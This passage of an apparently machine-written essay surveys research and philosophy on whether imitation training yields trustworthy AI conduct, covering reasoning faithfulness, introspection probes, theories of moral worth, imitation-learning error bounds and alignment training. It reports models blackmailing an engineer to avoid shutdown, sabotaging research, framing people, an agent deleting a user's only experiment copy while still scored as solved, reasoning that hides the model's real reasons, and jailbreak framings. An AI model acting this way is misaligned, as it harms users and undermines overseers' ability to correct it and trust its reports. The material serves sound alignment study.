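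If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20% of all answers follow it with no record in the reasoning. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in only seven models. In Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning hardly changed the gap.

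These figures probably overstate how often models fail to record a decision to follow the user's preference. Each preference had two sides, and answers matched the user's side between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. An answer can match by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to record. The researchers excluded cases in which a model already took a firm position without the cue, but that doesn't remove coincidences. If preferences from tools influence models less, coincidences would make up more of the matching answers in those cases and produce part of the gap. The older test is better in this respect because it counts only answers that changed.

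A good score on either test does not show that a model's reasoning is faithful in general. Causal bypassing applies here too, since a hint can cause a model to mention it and, separately, cause it to change its answer. A trace can also mention the planted hint but omit everything else that affected the answer. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave an argument each time.

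An agent's reasoning trace is most useful when it reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it will withhold a fact as a bargaining chip, as o3 did, its owner has good reason to investigate. If it writes only about honesty and fairness, those may not be the reasons for its choice, because models' moral justifications sometimes don't match what they choose.

### Reading the state from outside

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) compared a model's own reports with what a probe could read from its activations. It used the task of finding an altered sentence, this time among nine, with versions of OLMo 3 32B saved during pretraining. Early in pretraining, a probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. After pretraining and the further training that produced the released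 base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

So activations can contain information long before a model can report it. The experiment also makes success at this task look less impressive, because a probe could find the altered sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network with random parameters, compared with 11% by chance. An injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, and a model that learns to detect such an obvious trace may not be able to report anything subtler, such as why it preferred one job applicant to another.

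Reading a model's internal states from outside can also catch what the model leaves out, as Ferrara's probe did with the pain direction. But Ferrara knew which state to look for and had labelled examples of it. Nobody has labelled examples of "disregarded the customer's property for the sake of disk space", and a probe trained on the closest available examples may detect something else. Interpretability tools are even weaker at explaining behaviour nobody planned. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether these tools improved explanations of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, judged by whether the explanations predicted how that behaviour changes when the prompt changes. The tools gave no improvement, with or without written reasoning.

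A more promising approach is to examine how a model produces a self-report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging a self-report by whether the model uses the same internal structure to make a decision and to describe it. If it does, disturbing that structure should change both the decision and the description. If the model uses separate structures, the description is a separately produced explanation, even if it is accurate. This test doesn't require anyone to interpret what the model says.

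## Whether good conduct needs the right reasons

Training an agent to imitate good examples could achieve three things. It might make the agent reliable, so that it does the right thing in nearly every case it meets. It might make the agent's actions deserve moral credit, which philosophers call moral worth. And it might enable the agent to justify itself to the people it affects, by giving them reasons they can examine and dispute. A car buyer who wants to know about the brakes needs only reliability from the seller's agent, but an applicant whom an agent has turned down needs a justification. Moral credit matters to anyone deciding whether an agent is something people can praise or blame. An argument that imitation cannot achieve one of these often does not show that it cannot achieve the others.

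### Becoming good by practice

Aristotle holds in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, as they learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it. Moral virtue, in his view, comes from habit, while intellectual virtue comes mainly from teaching. His account of moral education, one of the most influential, therefore starts with something close to imitation. A child who shares her sweets because her parents insist is not yet generous, but she may become generous through habit.

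Practice also changes what people feel. Aristotle observed that someone who often keeps her temper becomes more even-tempered. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a policy, but it is unclear whether it changes anything comparable to a feeling. Li and colleagues extracted token scores from fine-tuned models, but these scores amount to a preference for some words over others, which is much less than a wish to be fair.

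Aristotle thought that a fully virtuous person also needs practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to judge what a situation calls for, including when to break a rule that usually holds. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons compare someone with good habits but little practical wisdom to a nice teenager, an example they take from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. The teenager means well and behaves well in familiar situations, but struggles when being kind to a friend would mean lying to her.

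Groff and Symons accept, for the sake of argument, that developers could train a machine to this level on a large set of admirable decisions, but they deny that it could become wise. They argue that no set of rules covers every situation and that a trained system can only follow rules or extrapolate from its examples, so the weights it gives to competing values will be arbitrary. If they are right, imitation makes an agent reliable only in routine cases, and the agent will have no good justification for what it does in hard ones.

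But the argument is weak, because nobody can write down a rule for recognising a face either, yet networks learn to do it from examples. One of the argument's main illustrations is a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that followed 19 rules and could not settle conflicts between them. Researchers can measure whether later models weigh conflicting considerations better.

### Credit for doing the right thing

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Few people would admire him for doing the right thing. One explanation is that his motive is unreliable, since cheating may one day be more profitable. Arpaly tests this explanation in *Moral Worth* by imagining a world where an invisible hand always makes honesty profitable. The shopkeeper would never cheat there, but he would still deserve no credit, because his reason for charging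 fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. For Arpaly, people deserve credit when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two views of when an action earns credit. On the first, the person must do it *because* it is right. On the second, which Arpaly holds, she need only act on the features that make it right, even if she doesn't know that they do. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits, 2010) also defends the second view, and holds that the reasons that move the person must coincide with the reasons that justify the act.

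One of two cases Arpaly uses to support her position is that of Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that murder is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. His sincere wish to do right is not enough to earn him moral credit for sparing her, because his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

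A person can deserve credit for doing the right thing without believing that it is right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance, he can't do it. On Arpaly's reading, their time together on the raft has led Huckleberry to see Jim as a person, although he never draws that conclusion. He helps Jim because Jim is a person, which is what makes helping him right, so he deserves credit even though he condemns the act. If he were merely squeamish about seeing a man in chains, as another philosopher has suggested, he would deserve none.

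Critics object that someone who acts rightly because of such a feature may still do so by luck. Someone who helps anybody struggling with a heavy load will also help a burglar carry out a safe. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that some reasons are conditional. The weight of a load might be a reason to help only if the person carrying it is doing nothing wrong. Someone whose motive includes that condition would not help the burglar, so it is no accident that she helps the right people.

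Arpaly's account doesn't require a learned agent to reflect consciously or be able to explain itself. But it does require concern for other people, which Arpaly takes to be a form of desire, and dependable behaviour can't replace that concern. A soldier who holds his position only because of drill may be as steady as a brave one, but Arpaly denies that he shows courage. He is probably the closest human parallel to an agent that developers have trained only on examples.

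### Knowing what is right and understanding why

Suppose a shopkeeper gives customers the right change only because a friend told her it was right. She isn't selfish, and her friend's advice is correct. Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that she has moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding. On this view, her action is right but earns her no credit, because she did not choose it for the reasons that make it right.

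Hills defines moral understanding by a set of abilities. Take the judgement that a seller should tell a buyer about worn brakes, because the buyer could be hurt. Someone who understands it accepts both the judgement and the reason, and in suitable circumstances can

1. follow another person's explanation of why the seller should speak up;
2. explain this in her own words;
3. conclude that the seller should speak up when she learns only that the buyer could be hurt;
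4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a faulty seat belt, from the facts of that case;
5. give the right reason when she is told only that the seller should speak up;
6. give the right reason in the similar case too.

Language models are trained on many moral explanations, so a model could learn to repeat the one about brakes by imitation. The abilities that involve the seat belt are better evidence of understanding, since a model needs more than a remembered answer about brakes to show them. They also explain why understanding makes people more reliable, because, as Hills points out, it lets them judge correctly in other circumstances.

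People without much understanding can still behave well by relying on someone else's. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising subtle cases, so he will make fewer mistakes if he believes the women who point them out. Hills agrees that some people should defer like this, although it falls short of the ideal. Sliwa sees nothing inherently wrong with trusting moral testimony, and Markovits thinks people can even earn credit for trusting it. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, although only the doctor knows why the medicine works. Hills answers that the expertise here belongs to the doctor, and that moral expertise likewise belongs to the person who gives the advice.

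Philosophers also disagree about what moral understanding is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the six abilities leave out what people learn from first-hand experience, and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can pass on understanding when it is cooperative and the listener does more than defer. Machine learning has the same contrast, since developers can train a model on answers alone or on answers with reasons.

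The people in these examples differ on all three counts.

| Person | Does the right thing | Deserves credit | Can justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's shopkeeper | while honesty pays | no | he can recite good reasons, but they are not his |
| The shopkeeper who follows advice | while the advice is good | no for Hills, possibly for Markovits | only by referring to her friend |
| Ron | only towards Jewish people | no | no, because his reason is a bad one |
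| Huckleberry Finn | towards someone he has come to know | yes, on Arpaly's reading | no, he thinks he is doing wrong |
| Someone with practical wisdom | even in unfamiliar cases | yes | usually |

An agent trained on examples alone is most like the shopkeeper who follows a friend's advice. But the shopkeeper can refer a dissatisfied customer to that friend, whereas the agent can't name any of the thousands of people whose judgements its policy blends.

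### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Few people may meet these standards. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) tells a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the pair will suffer emotionally, though the story says otherwise. Many eventually admit that they can't explain their judgement, but they don't give it up.

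Haidt concludes that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and reason about them afterwards, when somebody demands a justification. They then reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. In a study of American and Brazilian participants, many condemned offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much seeing the act would bother them predicted their judgements better than whether they thought it was harmful.

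If Haidt is right, people's justifications are often poor evidence of why they judged as they did. Language models have the same fault when they follow a planted hint and leave it out of their reasoning. Justifications are still useful because other people can check whether a reason is good, even if it came after the judgment. In Haidt's model, the reasons people give mostly work by changing other people's intuitions. Haidt also says he is describing how people judge, not how they should, and cites evidence that following intuition has led to bad public policy decisions. His examples are also unusual. He wrote the story of Julie and Mark to rule out the obvious reasons against what they did, but a buyer's safety is a good reason to mention the brakes.

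Quick judgements may also depend on earlier reasoning. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that people sometimes interrupt an automatic judgement by thinking, and that some automatic judgements are old conclusions that have become habits. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, cites research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly, updating its estimates of what is good or bad in a situation. He rejects the view that intuitions are fixed reactions. An experienced nurse who sees at once that a patient is too frightened to consent may be responding to the patient's fear without thinking of any principle.

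An action can be both spontaneous and done for a reason, but the reason must still play some part in it. Wu argues in *Attunement and Reason* that people cannot act on a reason without attending to it, so a nurse who acts because a patient is afraid has to notice the fear, even if she never puts it into words.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies to Railton that people still need grounds for trusting a particular intuition, however sophisticated the system that produced it. Huckleberry, for example, feels he ought to return Jim to his owner because his society trained his conscience, but he is reluctant to do so because of his time with Jim. Both feelings come from experience. He happens to act on the right one, but without reflection he has no way to tell which it is, and another boy might have followed his conscience.

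Railton's later paper *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. Railton thinks machines might acquire this capacity much as infants acquire language. With little explicit teaching, infants learn the structure behind the sounds by predicting what they will hear and learning from their errors. They also build models of other people's goals and beliefs, because other people are the most important part of their surroundings. In Railton's view, a machine that modelled people well and gave weight to their goals for their own sake could respond to moral features without human feelings. If so, imitation and prediction could supply reliability, and perhaps part of what Arpaly requires for credit. Railton does not claim that anyone has built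 such a machine.

### Why machines might not be moral agents

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) describes a man named Adam whose father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, his father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide what to tell the doctors, so he follows the recommendation of an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, and sleeps soundly that night. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although nobody would object if Adam used an app to work out his mortgage payments or left a strange engine noise to a mechanic. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference by saying that moral decisions belong to particular people. If Adam comes to regret what happened to his father, the remorse will be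 his, however good the advice was.

Sparrow argues that machines lack moral authority because the worth of moral advice depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it. A sentence that is profound from a wise person can be banal on a tea towel. He also argues that a machine's decisions are not decisions *for* the machine, because it makes no sense to imagine it tormented by guilt or changed by forgiveness. A machine might write that it was sorry, but people could not tell whether its remorse was real.

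These arguments concern credit and a demanding kind of justification, in which the speaker stands behind what she says, not reliability. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show more or less respect for people. He also says that there is no body of moral truths to use as training data. But a model can learn from ordinary text that bad brakes injure people and that buyers resent sellers who hide them, even if none of the writers has moral authority.

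*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story by giving Adam an AI companion, Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam has to decide soon and is about to flip a coin. He knew his father better than anyone else did, and Hal knows Adam best, so he asks Hal which choice fits his own values and his father's. Gogoshin doubts that readers will criticise Adam this time, and Adam remains responsible for the decision. The example makes a good case that a machine without moral authority can give useful advice. But Hal is good at predicting what Adam would choose, and if Adam were impatient to inherit, an accurate prediction would be bad advice. Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own.

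Gogoshin also points out that people more often fail to do what they know is right than fail to know it, usually because of selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention. Gogoshin suggests that a machine would be more likely to follow its own advice. Language models have so far given this idea little support. Llama 2 predicted that its opponent would play rock but did not play paper, and Ash correctly explained the problem with leaving programs running, but its own kept running. Gogoshin's point about remorse is more convincing. People may need remorse to notice wrongdoing and care about it, but a machine might do both in some other way.

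Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being without feelings can't be a moral agent, because nobody can understand what is wrong with hurting someone without knowing what pain is like. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. It gives to charity and apologises for its mistakes, without pleasure or guilt. On this view, a robot could carry a woman's shopping, but not because her arms ache, since nothing matters to the robot. For a machine without feelings, a value can only be an item on a list, perhaps with a number for its importance.

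As an argument about credit, this depends on whether caring about something requires feeling. Railton denies that it does. He compares intelligent machines with governments and companies, which keep agreements and hold themselves to norms without having a unified consciousness. Véliz could answer that governments and companies consist of people who do feel. She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce moral agency. But the imprisoned psychopaths who read about Grace judged failed attempts to poison her friend much as other inmates did. This suggests that they understood at least that part of morality, but it does not show that they cared about it.

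Véliz separately argues that instructions are unreliable because they can only be proxies for moral reasons, and proxies eventually fail. For example, a robot that avoids making people cry will refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers can add an exception for vaccines, but they will never foresee every case. This is a real danger for hand-written rules and for policies that have learned shallow cues. But it has little to do with feeling, because a moral zombie behaves exactly as people do and would therefore vaccinate the child.

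Véliz and Sparrow also worry about who is responsible when machines cause harm. If people blame an algorithm, the company that designed and deployed it may avoid responsibility, and punishing a machine that feels nothing would only be for show. This is a good reason to keep developers and owners responsible, but it isn't evidence about what machines can do. An agent could give an excellent justification for rejecting an application while its owner remained liable for the decision.

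Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, object to imitation itself. A program can learn chess by finding out which moves lead to victory, or it can copy strong players without needing to know what victory is. Their example of moral copying is the Moral Machine, an MIT project that collected 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. A system trained on those answers would also learn the respondents' prejudices. Researchers could leave sadists out of the survey, but only if they already knew that sadism was bad, so choosing the examples requires a moral standard that can't come from the examples. "Ethics is not an imitation game," Génova and colleagues conclude, because the number of people who would do something doesn't make it right.

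They accept that robots may learn to do the right thing, so their argument doesn't rule out reliable conduct. An agent that imitates well-chosen examples can be as reliable as they are, but it will repeat any error they share. The argument is strongest against the idea that imitation can justify conduct, since "most people would do this" is a poor answer to someone whom most people treat badly. Children also begin by copying whoever raises them, but by the age of three or four, according to Railton, they question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. A language model has at least some material for doing the same, since the text it imitates includes many people criticising one another's morals. It can imitate this criticism too, but it still needs some way to tell good criticism from bad.

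### Acting morally without a mind

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders defended the opposite position, which they called "mind-less morality". According to Véliz's summary, they hold that an agent is morally *accountable* for a good or evil result if its action caused it, but morally *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states, such as meaning to cause the result. A program that deletes a customer's photographs could be accountable without being responsible.

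Véliz objects that tornadoes also act without human help, and that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fit target for praise or blame. The tornado comparison is somewhat unfair, because Floridi and Sanders also require an agent to interact with its surroundings and to change its own rules as a result. The rest of the dispute is partly about the word "moral". Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense helps an engineer find, correct or shut down a system that caused harm, whatever is going on inside it, but it covers only reliability. They reserve responsibility for agents with the right intentional states, so they give no reason to think that copied behaviour earns credit.

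The philosopher John Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that everyone agrees has moral status, people should grant the robot the same status. He reasons that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has about other minds, so it would be inconsistent to accept it from people and animals but reject it from robots. Moral status here means that others have duties towards a being, such as a duty not to torment it. A newborn baby has this status but is not a moral agent, and nobody gives it credit or asks it to justify itself. We therefore cannot infer from Danaher's conclusion alone whether a well-behaved machine acts for moral reasons.

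Consistent good conduct is not strong enough evidence of motive to establish that something is a moral agent. People already distinguish a shopkeeper who is honest on principle from one who is honest because it is good for business, even when the two behave identically for years. The evidence is weaker still for a model trained on the words and actions of people who care about others, because it will resemble them whether or not it cares about anything. Researchers can also look beyond a machine's behaviour by examining and altering its activations, though imperfectly.

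### Two agents that always act alike

Two agents sell used cars, and both always tell buyers about worn brakes in the same words. One does so because it copies what honest sellers say, and the other because the buyer could be hurt. This difference could show in their behaviour if "always" covers only the sales observed so far, but not if it covers every situation they could face.

Two agents that have both disclosed faults in the cars they sold may behave alike only in the sales they have made so far. Arpaly describes a teacher, Steve, who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. This is to his credit if he is devoted to his students, but not if he has a blind work ethic that would serve him equally well as the manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory. To find out which, one would have to imagine him in a job where turning up does harm. Similarly, the two agents might differ when the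 usual reason for disclosure is missing, as when a buyer wants the car only for scrap metal. They might also differ when the reason is present without the familiar cue, as with a loose child-seat mounting that no sales dialogue mentions. A bonus for quick sales would test how strongly each agent's policy favours disclosure. For Arpaly, how much it takes to stop a person from doing right is one sign of how deeply she cares. Any difference in these tests would be a difference in reliability, which experiments on new situations can measure.

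Alternatively, the agents might behave alike throughout their working lives, because they never meet a buyer or a defect that would separate them. Buyers then lose nothing by dealing with the copying agent. The agents may still differ in how much credit they deserve, as two shopkeepers would in the world where honesty is always profitable. Because they also answer questions alike, either agent will tell a buyer who asks that it mentioned the brakes because she could be hurt. That reason justifies the disclosure equally well in both cases, but only one agent has correctly explained why it spoke. An owner who believed the copying agent's explanation might move it to a job where its motives, or lack of them, would affect what it did.

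Researchers with access to the agents' activations might not have to wait for that. They could suppress whatever represents the danger to the buyer. The agent that acts on the danger should then become less likely to mention the brakes, while the copying agent should behave as before. This would be the same kind of experiment as altering a model's record of whether Alice's belief is out of date. The result would show which representation the disclosure depends on, but not whether the agent cares about the buyer in any richer sense.

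Finally, if the agents would behave alike in every possible situation, it is hard to say what makes one of them a mere copy. The supposed copy warns a buyer whenever she faces a danger she doesn't know about, whatever the defect and whatever its owner has offered it, and stays quiet when there is no danger. Railton's definition would count it as sensitive to moral reasons, however it came to be so. Hills would find that it could explain itself and handle similar cases as well as the other agent. For Véliz, however, neither agent could act for moral reasons unless it could feel, and a record of honest sales would not show that it could, however long the record was.

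## How far imitated conduct carries into new situations

An agent that copies honest sellers and one whose goal is to protect the buyer behave alike until they meet a case the examples didn't cover. Such cases are bound to come up, because no developer can demonstrate everything an agent will face. Imitation can fail in these cases because a mistake has put the agent in a situation its demonstrators never got into, or because the agent has learned a rule that fits all the examples but isn't the one the demonstrators were following.

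### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose an agent has learned to sell cars from transcripts of honest sellers, and it tells a buyer that a car has had one owner when it has had three. The transcripts show how to avoid saying this but not how to take it back five messages later, since honest sellers rarely have to. Because the conversation is now unlike those in the training data, the agent's next message is more likely to be wrong as well.

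Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. Let ε be the rate at which the learner departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps in a run, each costing between 0 and 1, and J the expected total cost of a run. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

A learner that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time has an error rate of 0.001. Over 100 steps, it could lose the equivalent of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 steps. If each mistake lost one step and had no further effect, the loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps, a hundred times smaller.

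The number of steps is squared because a longer run gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. The loss reaches the full εT² = 10 if all the mistakes fall on the first step, because an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake there, and each run that makes one loses all 100 steps.

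This is a worst case, which assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a milder bound for mistakes that an expert could repair. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra loss is at most uTε, which is 0.1 in the example if u is 1. Here ε must be the error rate in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. In the paper's training method, DAgger, the learner therefore acts, the expert shows what to do in the resulting situations, and those answers are added to the training data before the process repeats. For the car-selling agent, the expert would have to write the message that corrects the false statement.

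More recent theory gives plain imitation better guarantees. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that maximise the log probability of the expert's actions, as language models do in supervised fine-tuning. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the upper bound on how far such a learner falls short of the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the run, provided that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The older bound still holds for a given error rate, but this training limits errors over whole runs better than that bound suggests. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert's actions vary in the same situation, as those of human sellers certainly would, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the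 length.

Mistakes cluster in practice. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After a wrong step, the next was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, the agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that hard tasks may cause both early and later mistakes, which would explain part of the clustering. The agents' training went beyond imitation, so the figures describe learned agents in general.

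Programming agents often recovered from mistakes they hadn't noticed, because the software gave them detailed feedback. But moral mistakes rarely produce an error message. In one run, an agent that ran out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

### Examples that fit more than one rule

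A learner that reproduces every example may still have learned something its trainers didn't intend. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things, because they favour American things, or for no further reason.

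The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They then trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on a varied collection of synthetic documents discussing a different specification. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

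The copy given documents about affordability also preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations never mentioned. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These tendencies were weaker in copies given the documents but not the cheese conversations. The earlier documents evidently determined which value the cheese conversations strengthened.

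A model trained on dialogues in which sellers disclose worn brakes could learn either to warn buyers of danger or to avoid complaints, because the dialogues fit both rules. Which rule it learns depends on what it had learned before.

Training a model on one value can also change others in ways developers would not expect from reading a list of values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each model's choices changed across 66 values. The values came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the activations associated with acting on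 each value was a much better predictor (0.45), though far from perfect.

### When learned norms conflict

Developers generally want a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but some requests bring these norms into conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that fine-tuning fails in such cases because it gives a model only shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways. Millière starts with how people handle conflicts between norms. A person on her way to meet a friend, as she promised, might have the chance to prevent a serious accident. She then has a reason to keep her promise and a stronger reason to break it. She can weigh the two and conclude what she ought to do all things considered.

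In Millière's view, fine-tuning on human preferences teaches no such procedure. It rewards a model for complying with some kinds of request and refusing others. When a new request resembles both kinds, the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly. Someone who wants harmful material can therefore frame the request so that helping seems more important than avoiding harm. Developers can train a model to resist each framing they discover, but the training carries over only to similar framings, and attackers can look for others.

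Millière also cites evidence that fine-tuning changes a model less than it seems to. Fine-tuning mainly affects the first few words of the answer to a sensitive request, leaves the underlying abilities in place, and loses much of its effect after a little further training on harmful examples.

Millière sets four conditions for a model's written reasoning to count as the missing deliberation. The model must notice the conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, settle the conflict by weighing them, and act on the result. DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025, sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then produced the harmful content anyway. Millière sees more promise in OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. But 28% of attacks on o1, which was trained this way, still succeeded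 in a test that used the most effective known techniques.

The account explains well why models that refuse a blunt request can comply with the same request in another setting. Its comparison with people is less well supported. As Millière acknowledges, fraudsters regularly persuade employees to break security rules by invoking urgency or authority. The paper claims that people resist such pressure far better than models, but this wasn't tested by giving both the same requests. The examples also come from models that are now old. If a lack of deliberation is the problem, models that learn to deliberate about ethics should behave much better in new situations.

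### Adding reasons to the examples

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers would sometimes do serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They think Claude 4 behaved badly because its safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, so when it acted alone with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

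The main experiments used three kinds of test scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. To reduce this, the researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned on those. The rate fell only to 15%, although every transcript showed the model turning down an opportunity much like those in the test.

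Next they changed how they produced the transcripts. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The model still behaved well in every transcript, but now discussed its ethical reasons more. In one original transcript, a model that inspects ships spends most of its answer on its own goals and the threat from a rival system, then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In one new transcript, a model notes that changing performance data would be falsification, calls the performance measure unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. Training on the new transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

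The most efficient training data was very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In one conversation, a security specialist at a power company asks whether to let automated defences disconnect more of the grid without human approval, since attacks now move faster than staff can authorise a response. The model declines to name a threshold. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse, and says that others in the company should share the decision.

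| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| good conduct in scenarios like the test, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| the same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| the same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice, without the step that rewrites the answers | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated assessment of misbehaviour than those trained on scenarios like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on cases close to a test can improve the score without improving the conduct the test is meant to measure.

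Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories could narrate a character's reasons as well as its actions, and most had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Separately, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations made the model improve faster on the tests, although the tools were of no use in those conversations. Some of the original failure therefore came from training data that was too uniform, regardless of whether the data included reasons.

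### Explanations, detailed rules and more examples

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in open models. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. They midtrained two models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations. In the tests, each model managed a company's email, discovered there that it was about to be replaced, and had an opportunity to do harm. For comparison, they skipped the midtraining and fine-tuned models on conversations that included written reasoning.

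| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| starting rate of harmful actions | 68% | 54% |
| fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to this result. The documents seem to determine how the model generalizes from the conversations, as they did in the cheese case.

A further experiment compared three specifications based on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations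 and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% and 2%, respectively. So explanations helped models apply rules as their writers meant them, but more detailed rules alone would provide much of the benefit.

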